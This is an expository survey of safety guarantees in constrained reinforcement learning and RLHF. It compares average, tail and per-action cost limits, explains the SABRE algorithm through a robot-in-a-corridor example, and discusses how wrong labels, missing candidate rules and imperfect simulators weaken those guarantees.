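An average cost, like an average loss of reward, can hide a rare disaster. A policy that has a cost of 0.1 in every episode has the same average cost as one that has a cost of 10 in one episode out of 100 and zero in the others. If 0.1 is a scuffed skirting board and 10 is a fall down the stairs, most owners would prefer one policy to the other.

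When costs cannot be negative, an average limit does give some protection against rare disasters. By *Markov's inequality*,

$$\Pr(C \ge c) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{c},$$

so with an average of 0.1, at most one episode in 100 can cost 10 or more, and at most one in 1,000 can cost 100 or more. If the cost simply counts unsafe actions, an average of 0.01 means that at least 99% of episodes contain none. A low enough limit on the average count therefore also limits the risk for a whole episode.

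This protection disappears when good behaviour can offset bad behaviour. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this problem "safety compensation". It counts a response as unsafe if its cost is above zero, and gives the example of a language model whose responses to two prompts cost −10 and +5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though one of its two responses is unsafe. In one of the paper's experiments, the starting model's average cost was below the limit, but nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under the average limit did not make the model safer, because it already met the limit.

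Peng and colleagues propose to count only the harmful part of each cost:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C, 0)\big] \le 0.$$

For the two responses above, the average cost is now $(0+5)/2 = 2.5$, so the model fails. Costs are never negative, so their average can be zero only if practically all of them are zero. A limit of zero on the average therefore applies to practically every response. Even a slightly higher limit loses this property. If the designer tolerates an average of 0.01, a response with a cost of 10 may occur once in 1,000 times.

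Peng and colleagues think it is extremely hard, and perhaps impossible, to find a language model that is safe in every response, and they claim only better safety on nearly all prompts. *Safe RLHF* (2023), which introduced separate models for helpfulness and harm, also began with a limit on every response, but switched to a limit on the average because safety is hard to guarantee for all possible responses.

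High scores can also compensate for low ones when no score is negative. In one simulation, Chen and colleagues require an average harmlessness of at least 3, and a trajectory can score between 0 and about 6.7. If the environment allowed it, a policy could score 0 in 55% of its episodes and 6.7 in the rest and still meet the requirement.

### Limits on the worst outcomes

A designer who finds the average too weak and a limit on every outcome unattainable can limit the *tail*, meaning the worst few per cent of outcomes. The usual measure is the *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, which is the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. Three policies with the same average cost show how it works:

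| Policy | Average | Worst 10% | Worst 5% | Worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs 0.1 every time | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Costs 10 in one episode out of 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Costs 100 in one episode out of 1,000 | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 10 |

Limiting the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes to 1 excludes the second and third policies and ensures that at least 95% of episodes have a cost of no more than 1. But the last two rows are identical, because CVaR is an average within the tail. To distinguish a fall from a house fire that is ten times rarer and ten times worse, the designer would have to average over less than the worst 1% of episodes, and would need many more episodes to estimate that average.

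Zhao, Aguilar Escamill and colleagues (2024), in *RA-PbRL*, show that an agent can learn about the tail from comparisons. They work with rewards, so the bad tail is the low end:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha F^{-1}(u)\,du,$$

where $X$ is a trajectory's total reward and $F^{-1}(u)$ is the level that a fraction $u$ of trajectories does not exceed. They assume a known link function and a total reward that is a weighted sum of known features of the trajectory. In each round, the learner runs two policies and a person picks the better trajectory. The learner keeps every policy that could still have the best tail, given the answers so far and what it has seen of the environment. It then runs the two whose tails might differ most.

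The method's total shortfall from the best achievable tail performance provably grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, up to logarithmic factors. The bound is proportional to $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the fraction of worst outcomes considered, so it is 20 times as large for the worst 5% as for the plain average. In simulations with four states, three actions and six steps, the method had a much smaller shortfall than two earlier algorithms.

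This theorem contains no safety limit. The agent finds the policy with the best tail, but that tail may still be terrible. While learning, the agent also deliberately runs policies whose tails are uncertain. Comparisons are enough to find the best tail, but keeping the tail above a definite level also requires safety labels, just as a limit on the average does.

A tail measure can also apply to each step separately. Zhao and colleagues distinguish *static* risk, which measures the worst fraction of whole episodes, from *nested* risk, which takes the worst fraction again at every step. Suppose each of 50 steps independently costs 1 with probability 10%. The average total is 5, and the worst 10% of episodes cost about 9 on average. The nested risk is 50, because it counts the bad outcome at every step. Nested risk is easier to calculate step by step, but its value is hard to interpret, and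 few designers could say what limit to put on it. Static risk is easy to interpret, but the best policy may then depend on the whole history of the episode so far.

A still stricter option is to constrain the whole distribution of costs. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), a method called RAD does this with a *dominance* constraint. In the usual form of this constraint, the policy may not exceed any cost level more often than a reference distribution does, so a good result at one level cannot offset a bad one at another.

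### Which policies the guarantee covers

A learning agent runs many policies before it settles on one. If their constraint margins alternate between +0.1 and −0.1, the average margin over training is zero, so the policies satisfy the constraint on average even though half of them violate it.

The average is meaningful if the designer picks one of these policies at random before each episode. The resulting mixture has an average margin of exactly zero and meets the limit, although half of its episodes come from a policy that breaks it. If the designer instead keeps the last policy, its margin is +0.1 or −0.1 depending on when training stopped. Averaging only the violations, as with the costs above, gives 0.05, which shows that some of the policies break the limit.

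This pattern occurs in practice. Chen and colleagues classify Liu and colleagues' guarantee as one about the average over training, and in Chen's simulation about two thirds of the policies that Liu's method produced broke a limit. Chen and colleagues instead require *every* policy the agent runs to be feasible, including the slightly altered copies that some algorithms run to find out which changes help. A policy with a margin of +0.02 is feasible, but an altered copy may have a margin of −0.01, and people will see that copy's responses too.

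Whether a guarantee must cover every policy used during training or only the final one depends on where training takes place. If the robot learns in a simulator, nobody gets hurt when an intermediate policy makes it fall down the stairs, so a guarantee for the final policy is enough. A robot that learns in its owner's house needs a guarantee for every policy. Chen and colleagues argue that language models can also need one for every policy, because developers may inspect or deploy a policy before training ends.

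The guarantee ensures only that policies stay within the safety limit. In Chen and colleagues' theorem, a policy is feasible if its *average* harmlessness is high enough, so every policy during training can be feasible and still produce some harmful responses.

### How certain the guarantee is

Bennett and colleagues guarantee safety with certainty. The $\delta$ in their theorem applies only to how good the final policy is and how many labels the agent needs.

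Most other guarantees hold with probability $1-\delta$, and $\delta$ adds up over policy updates just as risk adds up over steps. Chen and colleagues prove that all their policies are feasible with probability at least $1-T\delta$, where $T$ is the number of updates and $\delta$ is the chance that the estimates for one update are wrong. Their simulation ran 2,000 updates, so with $\delta = 0.01$ the bound is −19, which guarantees nothing. A confidence level of 95% for the whole run requires $\delta = 0.000025$. The sampling error in their bound depends on $\delta$ only through the logarithm of $1/\delta$, so with three limits, keeping that error the same takes only about 2.3 times as many trajectories per update as $\delta = 0.05$ would.

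A guarantee for the long run is weaker. Suppose a theorem bounds the average violation over $T$ updates by $1/\sqrt{T}$. Between 100 and 10,000 updates, the bound on the average falls from 0.1 to 0.01, but the bound on the *total* violation rises from 10 to 100. Such a theorem shows that the method eventually works, but it may do a lot of harm before then.

### Two probabilities in one theorem

The theorem of Wachi and colleagues has two nested probabilities. With probability at least $1-\Delta$, the labels were not misleading, so the learner's safety estimates are within their stated error. If the estimates are that accurate, the agent completes the rest of the episode without an unsafe action with probability at least $1-\delta$.

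If $\Delta = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$, and 1,000 robots are each trained separately on their own labels, then on average at least 950 of them will have estimates within the stated error. Each of those robots has at most a 1% chance of being unsafe in any given episode. The theorem guarantees nothing about the rest, which could fall down the stairs in every episode.

If we pick a robot at random and watch one episode, the episode is safe with probability at least $0.95 \times 0.99 \approx 94\%$. This figure is of little use to someone who owns one robot, because her risk depends on the labels it learned from. If the labels were good, each episode has at most a 1% chance of an unsafe action, and the robot has at least a 37% chance of completing 100 episodes without one. If the labels were misleading, the same error is present in every episode, and running the robot more often will not average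 it out.

The two risks also have different remedies. More labels reduce the chance that the estimates are badly wrong, but they do not remove the chance that the wheels slip or that a borderline action turns out badly. To reduce that second risk, the robot has to stay further from the stairs, which usually means cleaning less.

A theorem about an average may need only the outer probability. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) test a finished language model on data held back from its training, and prove that their procedure has probability at most $\delta$ of returning a model whose average cost is above the limit. With $\delta = 0.05$, at most one run of the procedure in 20 returns such a model. This does not mean that 95% of responses are safe, because a model that meets the average limit may still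 give unsafe responses half of the time, as Peng and colleagues' did.

### What harm is measured against

Chittepu and colleagues' theorem is about the cost that a *learned cost model* assigns, and this can differ from true harm. Suppose the cost model gives every response a cost of −0.2. It is right for 98% of them, but the other 2% are dangerous instructions that it fails to recognise, with a true cost of 20. The learned average is −0.2, within a limit of zero, while the true average is

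$$0.98 \times (-0.2) + 0.02 \times 20 \approx +0.2.$$

Testing the model on a million more prompts would make the designer more certain of the −0.2 but would not reveal the error, because the same cost model would score the new responses.

Another weakness of their cost model is that Chittepu and colleagues trained it only on comparisons, whereas *Safe RLHF* also used labels of harmful and harmless responses. Comparisons cannot locate a limit, so a cost of zero need not match the point at which people begin to call a response harmful. They still set the limit at zero in most of their experiments. The theorem remains correct, but the designer does not know how much real harm that limit allows.

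Another possible standard is an *earlier policy*. In *High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback*, Tse, Thomas and Niekum (2025) let the user choose any initial policy and guarantee that the probability of returning a worse one is at most $\delta$. "Worse" refers to the true reward, which nobody observes, and not just to a learned score. But if a robot falls in 8% of its episodes under the initial policy, a new policy under which it falls just as often can satisfy the guarantee. So can one under which it falls more often, if the reward gives enough weight to clean floors. If someone repeats the procedure ten times with $\delta = 0.05$, each time starting from the latest policy, the guarantee ensures only that the chance of never getting a worse policy is at least 50%.

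Bennett et al., Wachi et al., Liu et al. and Chen et al. all state their guarantees in terms of true safety. But they have to infer true safety from people's answers, so the guarantees depend on correct labels or a correct link function.

Only the guarantee from Bennett and colleagues, among those in the table below, covers every action with certainty. If the cost counts unsafe actions, it also covers whole episodes, averages and tails, but a guarantee on any of those does not imply that every action is safe.

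| Work | What it limits | When | How surely | Measured against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bennett and colleagues | Each action | Throughout training and afterwards | With certainty | True safety, from error-free labels |
| Wachi and colleagues | All remaining actions in an episode | At every step during training | $1-\delta$, inside $1-\Delta$ | True safety, through a link function |
| Zhao and colleagues | Nothing; maximises the reward in the worst tail | Total shortfall over training | $1-\delta$ | The best achievable tail under the true reward |
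| *Safe RLHF* | Average cost | Final policy | No formal guarantee | Learned cost model |
| Liu and colleagues | Average harmlessness | On average over training | In the long run | True limit, through a link function |
| Chen and colleagues | Average harmlessness, for each of several limits | Every policy run | $1-T\delta$ | True limit, through a link function |
| Chittepu and colleagues | Average cost | Final policy | $1-\delta$ | Learned cost model |
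| Tse and colleagues | Loss of performance | Final policy | $1-\delta$ | Initial policy, under the true reward |

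## Learning from error-free labels without ever acting unsafely

Bennett and colleagues can guarantee safety with certainty because their robot takes an action only if the action is safe under every rule that still fits the labels. Their algorithm, SABRE, sends the robot to places where those rules disagree and asks a person about those places between episodes. The safety proof is only a few lines long. Most of the mathematics shows that, even with this restriction, the robot needs few labels to end up almost as good as the best safe policy.

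### What the labels leave open

The designer begins with a set $\mathcal{F}$ of candidate safety rules. Each rule $f$ classifies every pair of state and action as safe or unsafe, and one of the rules, $f^\star$, is the true one. After the robot has collected a set $D$ of labelled pairs, the *version space* contains the candidate rules that agree with every label:

$$\mathcal{V}(D) = \{f \in \mathcal{F} : f(s,a) = c \text{ for every } (s,a,c) \in D\}.$$

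The *region of disagreement* for an action $a$ contains the states in which these surviving rules give different answers about that action:

$$\mathrm{RD}^a(D) = \{s : f(s,a) \ne f'(s,a) \text{ for some } f, f' \in \mathcal{V}(D)\}.$$

Outside this region, a label would give the robot no new information. SABRE takes this idea from CAL, a 1994 algorithm named after its inventors, Cohn, Atlas and Ladner. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) describes CAL's single principle as never asking for a label that the learner could work out from what it already knows.

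Write $\Pi_{\text{safe}}(f)$ for the policies that would take only safe actions if $f$ were the true rule, together with the known safe policy $\pi_{\text{safe}}$. The robot may use only the policies that belong to this set for every surviving rule:

$$\Pi(D) = \bigcap_{f \in \mathcal{V}(D)} \Pi_{\text{safe}}(f).$$

The safety proof involves no probabilities. Correct labels never eliminate the true rule $f^\star$, so it is always in the version space, and every policy in $\Pi(D)$ is therefore safe under $f^\star$. $\Pi(D)$ is never empty because it always contains $\pi_{\text{safe}}$.

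Suppose each rule scores an action by a weighted sum of known features and classifies it as safe if the score is at least zero. In practice the robot then computes only the lowest and highest scores that any surviving rule gives the action, instead of going through the rules one by one. If the lowest score is at least zero, the action is safe, and if the highest is negative, the action is unsafe. Otherwise the robot has to ask. It finds each of the two scores by solving a *linear program*, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly.

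### A corridor with an unknown edge

In this example, a robot moves along a corridor that ends in a staircase somewhere within its first ten tiles, numbered 0 to 9. It starts every episode on tile 0 and can roll forward one tile per step. Under the candidate rule $f_e$, tile $e$ is the last one before the drop, so "forward" is safe on every earlier tile and unsafe from tile $e$ on. There are ten such rules, and the true one is $f_6$. The known safe policy is to stand still.

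At first, standing still is the only action the robot knows to be safe, so it sees only tile 0. After the episode, it asks whether "forward" would have been safe there. The owner answers "safe", which eliminates $f_0$. All nine remaining rules allow one step forward, so in the next round the robot rolls to tile 1 and asks the same question about that tile.

| Round | Furthest tile seen | Label for "forward" there | Possible last tiles |
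|---|---|---|---|
| Before any label | none | none | 0 to 9 |
| 1 | 0 | safe | 1 to 9 |
| 2 | 1 | safe | 2 to 9 |
| 3 | 2 | safe | 3 to 9 |
| 4 | 3 | safe | 4 to 9 |
| 5 | 4 | safe | 5 to 9 |
| 6 | 5 | safe | 6 to 9 |
| 7 | 6 | unsafe | 6 |

Bennett and colleagues limit questions to observed states because a state may be something like a camera image, and nobody can label an image that the robot has not yet taken. In the corridor, the robot therefore learns one step further per round. If it could ask about any tile, it could halve the number of surviving rules with each question and would need at most four questions.

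Numerical readings would let the robot extrapolate, as in the staircase example. If "forward" has a safety score of 3.0 on tile 0 and 2.5 on tile 1, and the score falls in a straight line, the robot can calculate without going past tile 1 that the score reaches the limit of zero at tile 6. But if the score drops faster after tile 1, the robot will overestimate how far it can safely go.

### The two loops

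SABRE repeats the corridor procedure in houses of any shape. Each round of the outer loop, called an *epoch*, goes as follows:

1. The robot works out which policies it knows to be safe from the labels so far. It keeps to this set for the whole epoch.
2. It gives itself a reward of 1 for every state in which it is unsure about some action, and 0 for all others. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then looks for a policy in the set that earns as much of this reward as possible.
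3. It runs this policy for $m$ episodes and asks the owner about every uncertain action in the states it has seen.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has done them $B$ times, and then starts a new epoch.

After $N$ epochs, the robot stops asking and looks for the policy with the most real reward among those it knows to be safe.

The inner loop is necessary because a house can have several corridors. If three lead off the hall, the first exploring policy may go down only one. Once the owner has labelled what the robot saw there, the robot gets no more exploration reward for that corridor, so the next policy goes down another. The outer loop then lets the robot go one step further in all three. Bennett and colleagues suspect that a better proof might need only one loop.

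SABRE can use any reinforcement learning algorithm in step 2, provided that it keeps to the permitted policies. A simple way to ensure this is to put a filter between the algorithm and the robot's wheels. Whenever the algorithm picks an action not known to be safe, the filter substitutes the action of the known safe policy.

A simpler robot would pursue the real reward, switch to the known safe policy whenever it reached an uncertain state, and ask about that state afterwards. Bennett and colleagues could not prove much about this approach, because nothing in it makes the robot resolve its uncertainty. If the kitchen is dirty enough, the robot may clean it every day and never learn that the corridor leads to a larger, dirtier room.

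### What caution costs

The next question is how much reward the robot loses by avoiding actions that are safe but that it does not know to be safe. Let $\text{SubOpt}(\hat\pi;\Pi')$ be the amount by which the value of policy $\hat\pi$ falls short of the best value in a set $\Pi'$. Let $U(D)$ be the highest probability, among all truly safe policies, of meeting at least one state in an episode where the robot is unsure about some action. Lemma 1 of the paper states that for every policy $\hat\pi$ in $\Pi(D)$,

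$$\text{SubOpt}(\hat\pi;\Pi_{\text{safe}}) \le \text{SubOpt}(\hat\pi;\Pi(D)) + H\,U(D),$$

where $\Pi_{\text{safe}}$ is the set of all truly safe policies.

To see why, take the best safe policy and alter it to switch to $\pi_{\text{safe}}$ in any uncertain state. The altered policy takes only actions known to be safe, so it belongs to $\Pi(D)$. It behaves like the original unless it meets an uncertain state, which happens with probability at most $U(D)$. Each step's reward is between 0 and 1, so switching lowers the return by at most $H$ when it happens, and by at most $H \cdot U(D)$ in expectation. In an episode of 50 steps with $U(D) = 0.1\%$, incomplete knowledge of safety lowers the expected return by at most 0.05 out of a possible 50.

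It is therefore enough to make $U(D)$ small, and the exploration reward in step 2 serves exactly this purpose.

### The theorem

Let $\epsilon$ be the loss of reward that the designer will accept. Theorem 2 states that, with suitable numbers of epochs, rounds and episodes, SABRE returns a policy with

$$\text{SubOpt}(\hat\pi;\Pi_{\text{safe}}) \le \epsilon \quad \text{with probability at least } 1-\delta.$$

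Ignoring constants and minor logarithmic factors, the number of episodes is at most

$$H^4\,\frac{1}{\epsilon}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta}\; d_\Pi\, d_\theta^2\, d_{VC} \;+\; H\, d_\Pi\, n_{\text{Alg}}\!\left(\frac{\epsilon}{H^2},\delta\right),$$

and the number of labels, again with probability at least $1-\delta$, is at most

$$A\,H^2\,\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta}\; d_\Pi\, d_\theta^2\, d_{VC}.$$

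Here $A$ is the number of actions, and $n_{\text{Alg}}$ is the number of episodes the chosen reinforcement learning algorithm needs to reach a given accuracy. If this algorithm fails, or if the robot is unlucky in what it sees while exploring, the final policy may clean badly, but it will still be safe.

Tightening $\epsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.001 requires about 3 times as many labels but at least 100 times as many episodes. For all three algorithms that Bennett and colleagues consider, the number of episodes grows with $1/\epsilon^2$, so the factor is 10,000. This is still a sensible trade if the robot can practise unattended and its owner would rather answer fewer questions.

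The other three quantities measure how complicated the problem is. The *VC dimension* $d_{VC}$ is the largest number of state-action pairs that the candidate rules can label in every possible way. For the corridor it is 1, because no candidate rule makes "forward" unsafe on a near tile and safe on a farther one. The *policy-cover dimension* $d_\Pi$ is the number of policies needed to cover every place that any permitted policy visits often. It is never more than the number of states. In the house, it is roughly the number of corridors.

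The *disagreement coefficient* $d_\theta$ measures how much nearly correct rules can disagree with each other. In a long corridor of narrow tiles, rules that put the edge close to its true place disagree only on the tiles around it, and the coefficient is about 2. But suppose the only possible hazard is a dropped screw on one of 100 tiles, the robot is equally likely to be on any of them, and there is actually no screw. Every candidate rule is then right about at least 99 tiles, but together the rules leave all 100 in doubt, so the coefficient is 100. Each label clears only one tile. The VC dimension is still 1, so even a simple set of rules can take many labels to narrow down.

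### Why the proof works

Suppose an exploring policy spends 20% of its steps in uncertain states. If the owner labels enough of these states, any rule that is often wrong will almost certainly contradict one of the labels. The rules that fit every label are therefore all close to the truth, and the disagreement coefficient limits how much they can still disagree. With a large enough batch of episodes, this policy will spend at most 10% of its steps in uncertain states.

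To extend this to every policy the robot may use in the epoch, Bennett and colleagues add up the uncertain shares of the $d_\Pi$ covering policies. If the worst permitted policy has an uncertain share of $\mu$, this sum is at most $d_\Pi\,\mu$. They show that each round of the inner loop removes at least $\mu/8$ from the sum until the worst share has halved. This must happen within $8 d_\Pi$ rounds, because otherwise the sum would have fallen to zero by then. Repeated halving makes the worst share as small as the designer wants.

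The outer loop then works as it did in the corridor. All policies share the same distribution of starting states, so after one epoch the robot nearly always knows which first actions are safe. It can then reach almost everything that a safe policy could reach in one step, and the second epoch does the same for the second action. After $H$ epochs it has covered the whole episode, which is why the theorem sets $N = H$.

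This also explains why the robot needs far fewer labels than episodes. Each halving of the uncertainty takes roughly the same number of labels, but it makes uncertain states half as common, so the robot then has to run about twice as many episodes to find the same number of them.

### The experiment

Bennett and colleagues tested SABRE in a small simulated *block MDP* with 4 actions, a horizon of 5 and 21 hidden states. In a block MDP, the agent never observes the hidden state. It receives a noisy signal that differs at each visit, but no two hidden states can produce the same signal. In this test, the agent also receives safety features for each action, and the true safety rule is linear in these features.

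The rewards in this world favor learning in the wrong order. One path earns up to 2.8 points in total but reveals the safety features slowly. Another loses 1 point per step but reveals them quickly. The known safe action leads to a path with no reward, and unsafe actions lead to a separate path.

SABRE ran for 7,000 episodes. In each of 5 epochs, the agent practised exploring for 1,000 episodes and gathered states for labelling in another 100, so it spent 5,500 episodes learning what was safe. It then optimised the reward for 1,000 episodes and ran the resulting policy for the last 500. In 5 repetitions, the agent took no unsafe action and ended close to the best possible score. An ordinary agent that ignored safety ended with a similar score but took many unsafe actions while learning. SABRE needed labels for about 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered. If that percentage refers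 to the 35,000 pairs in its episodes, it requested about 70 labels.

The agent took no unsafe actions. This shows that the program is correct, but the proof had already ruled out unsafe actions because the true rule was among the candidates, the labels were correct and the agent had a safe action from the start.

The reward result is more informative, because the theorem does not explain it. For a block MDP with $S$ hidden states, the paper's bound on the number of episodes is proportional to

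$$\frac{H^9 S^9 A^4}{\epsilon^2}.$$

With $H = 5$, $S = 21$, $A = 4$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, this is about $4 \times 10^{22}$, even before multiplying by the remaining factors. The agent managed with 7,000. The bound also assumes a reinforcement learning algorithm that provably finds a near-optimal policy, whereas the experiment used *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a popular algorithm that lacks this guarantee. The proof can require more than 2,000 rounds of the inner loop per epoch in a world of this size, and the experiment used one. SABRE can evidently do far better than its worst case in easy worlds, but a designer cannot use the theorem to tell in advance whether a world is easy.

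The simpler approach, which pursues reward and asks about any uncertain states it meets, did almost as well in this test, even though the test world was designed to favour deliberate exploration. SABRE learned the safety rule with fewer rounds of labelling, but Bennett and colleagues call the simpler approach a strong baseline and leave open whether it has similar guarantees. The main benefit of the two loops so far is therefore that they make a proof possible.

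### If the true rule is not a candidate

The safety proof requires the true rule to be in $\mathcal{F}$. Suppose the corridor also has an open cellar hatch on tile 4. The owner sets the robot down on tile 5 and later confirms that "forward" is safe there. Every candidate rule consistent with this label puts the edge beyond tile 5, so the robot concludes that "forward" is safe on tiles 0 to 5 and does not ask about any of them. The next time it starts on tile 0, it falls into the hatch. All its labels were correct, but it skipped questions whose answers it believed it could deduce. SABRE saves labels in the same way.

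The designer could add rules with hatches to the candidates. If she allows every combination of safe and unsafe tiles, the true rule is certain to be among them, but each label then gives information only about its own tile. That is tolerable in a corridor with ten tiles. But a robot that works from camera images never sees exactly the same image twice, so it could never be sure that any action except standing still was safe.

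Bennett and colleagues run into this problem with *kernel methods*, which allow curved boundaries of almost any shape. With the most flexible kernels, any set of labels is possible, so every unlabelled point stays in the region of disagreement forever. To fix this, they assume a minimum gap between safe and unsafe points, but this is another assumption about the true rule that the designer may get wrong. They also suggest letting a neural network learn the safety features, but then there is no guarantee that a linear rule over those features is correct.

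The problem remains with numerical feedback. The SafeOpt family of methods explores safely using noisy numerical readings, but it needs an upper limit on how sharply the unknown safety function can vary. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) shows in experiments that setting this limit too low can easily lead to unsafe choices. If the limit is too high, the learner can be left with nothing new that it is allowed to try. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) argues that engineers currently have no way to derive a valid limit from what they typically know about a system. The designer of a SABRE robot faces the same difficulty when deciding which rules to include.

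### What one wrong label does

The two kinds of wrong label have different consequences. Suppose the owner mistakenly answers "unsafe" on tile 2. Only $f_2$ remains, so the robot never goes further and tiles 3 to 6 stay dirty. It also never discovers the mistake, because it has no uncertainty left to resolve.

If the owner instead answers "safe" on tile 6, the surviving rules put the last tile at 7, 8 or 9. The robot now classifies rolling forward from tile 6 as safe and predicts that doing so will lead to an uncertain state, so the exploration reward sends it over the edge in the next epoch.

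With 70 questions and a 1% chance of error on each, the chance of at least one wrong label is about 51%. Asking three people each question and taking the majority answer would reduce this to about 2% if their errors are independent, but it doesn't help when all three overlook the same hazard. With either one labeler or three, the guarantee no longer holds with certainty. How often people actually mislabel has to be measured.

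Wrong labels can also contradict each other or the correct ones. Suppose that in one batch of episodes the owner sets the robot down on tiles 0, 2 and 4, and labels "forward" as safe, unsafe and safe, respectively. No single edge fits these labels, so the version space is empty. By the printed definition, a policy belongs to $\Pi(D)$ if it is safe under every surviving rule. When no rule survives, every policy meets this condition, including one that drives the robot down the stairs. The region of disagreement is also empty, so the robot asks no further questions and maximises its reward without any safety limit.

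The linear programs have the same flaw. A rule with all weights equal to zero gives every action a score of zero, which the programs allow for both "safe" and "unsafe" labels. If the rules are linear in the tile number, this is the only rule left after the three labels above. The highest and lowest scores of every action are then both zero, so the robot treats every action as safe.

A programmer can easily prevent this by having the robot fall back on $\pi_{\text{safe}}$ when no proper rule fits the labels. In their experiment, Bennett and colleagues updated the region of disagreement after each label instead of after each batch. The robot then asks a question only if two rules that fit the labels so far give different answers to it, so at least one rule still fits whichever answer the owner gives. But because a contradiction cannot arise, no later answer can reveal an earlier mistake.

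Active learning has a more tolerant approach to noise. *Activized Learning* (2011) notes that methods based on disagreement extend naturally to noisy labels and to sets of candidates that lack the true rule. The learner can compare how often the rules err instead of discarding a rule at its first wrong answer. According to *Rates of convergence in active learning* (2011), such comparisons become much easier as the region of disagreement shrinks, because differences between the rules are clearer there. Such a learner ends up with a rule that is rarely wrong, which is a weaker result than never taking an unsafe action.

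*Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024) comes closer to what a safety guarantee needs, because its algorithm respects an unknown limit at every step despite noisy feedback. However, the algorithm applies to a series of separate decisions, and the paper leaves the extension to reinforcement learning, where one move determines what the agent can do next, to future work.

### A safe policy before the first label

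The robot can safely stand still on a landing while it waits for labels. For other machines, Bennett and colleagues suggest an action that ends the episode early or hands control to an expert. But a car in the fast lane of a motorway cannot safely stop, and a drone that switches itself off falls. The known safe policy has to be safe in every state the agent can reach, so the agent must not be able to reach a state with no safe action. The designer has to guarantee this before the agent collects any labels.

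Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, use neither the safe policy nor the labels. Their agent can instead ask a mentor to show it what to do in the current situation. In each round, the agent's action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe. The agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities, which is its chance of never causing a catastrophe, but it never learns what the probabilities are.

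Plaut and colleagues first show that, in general, an agent that asks for help less and less often is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. They then assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn, and that what the mentor did in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. Under these assumptions, they give an algorithm whose chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's, while the share of rounds in which it asks for help falls towards zero.

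For the vacuuming robot, this approach would have both benefits and drawbacks. The owner would have to be present while the robot works, which SABRE was meant to avoid by asking its questions between episodes. The designer would still have to choose the known class of mentor policies correctly, since it plays much the same role as the set of candidate rules. The robot would also be only as safe as its mentor. Their main model treats rounds as separate decisions, and *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) studies the case where a move cannot be undone.

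### Questions about actions the robot has not taken

SABRE takes only actions already known to be safe, so its questions are about actions it has not taken. The owner looks at an image from tile 6 and has to say what would happen if the robot rolled forward. This is easy when the image shows a staircase, but much harder for a doctor judging a dose that the patient never received.

In other methods, people judge only behaviour they have seen. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024), an evaluator labels some of the agent's trajectories. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), a person only has to stop the robot when its behaviour becomes unsafe. The robot learns from these stops which situations to avoid, with a statistical guarantee of recognising unsafe states. The guarantee does not depend on any particular form of safety rule,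 so a correct set of candidates is not needed. But such feedback includes an example of danger only after the robot has been in danger, so these methods cannot guarantee that the robot will always stay safe.

Pflueger and Everett (2025), in *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control*, replace the judge with a simulator. They assume that the robot can't return from an unsafe state, such as the bottom of the stairs. Before the robot acts, the program simulates the action and searches for a way back to the previous position. If it finds one, the action counts as safe. If it doesn't, the robot tries a different action, and after several failures it abandons the run.

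They compared this test with the true safety rule in 300,000 simulated trajectories of 10 steps each. The two disagreed 264,064 times when the simulated robot had to return to within 0.075 units of its previous position, and 27,974 times when the tolerance was 0.15. In every case, the test had rejected a safe action, but Pflueger and Everett warn that a looser tolerance makes it more likely to pass an unsafe one. The simulator also has to be accurate, because safety depends on the quality of the check. In the experiments in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), an agent with a valid safety filter committed no violations, while one with an approximate filter committed some, though far fewer than agents without a filter.

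Even a perfect simulator would miss some kinds of harm. The test would classify rolling over an electrical cord and damaging it as safe, because the robot can return to exactly where it was. Bennett and colleagues list cords and the owner's possessions among the things their robot must avoid. For hazards like these, somebody still has to tell the robot what counts as harm.

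## Staying safe for a whole episode with noisy labels

SABRE needs a policy that is safe in every state, but Wachi and colleagues object that a car travelling at 100 km/h one metre from a brick wall has no safe action left. An agent driving a fast car has to avoid such states well before it reaches them, and it may have to do so even when some labels are wrong and some roads are slippery.

### When the agent knows where each action leads

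If the road is dry and the brakes always work the same way, the agent can calculate the last moment to brake before hitting a wall. A car at 100 km/h that loses 8 m/s of speed every second needs about 48 metres to stop. It can still stop in time from 60 metres away, but at 40 metres a crash is certain, even though the car hasn't reached the wall yet.

SPO-LF, an algorithm published by Wachi and colleagues in 2021, can rely on calculations of this kind because the designer tells the agent where each action leads. The agent measures safety in its current state and senses the features of nearby states. From these it estimates how safe each nearby state is and subtracts a margin for error. It enters a state only if this lower estimate meets the safety limit, if it can get there through other states that meet the limit, and if it can return afterwards to states already classified as safe. The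 agent never reaches 100 km/h at 40 metres from the wall, because it could not return from there to those states.

In early trials the agent often stayed put because its preferred state was not yet known to be safe. Wachi and colleagues therefore added a rule that sends it to the permitted state with the most uncertain features whenever the safety limit blocks its preferred move.

SPO-LF took no unsafe actions in the grid-world test, where an agent that ignored safety took 3.4 on average and a random agent took 49. In the second test, a Safety Gym task, the agent had to reach a goal without entering hazards. SPO-LF again took no unsafe actions in 200 runs, and it earned about as much reward as three standard methods for constrained reinforcement learning, all of which made mistakes while learning.

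None of this helps if the agent misjudges the road surface. On a wet surface that halves the braking force, the car needs 96 metres to stop, and an agent that planned for 48 hits the wall.

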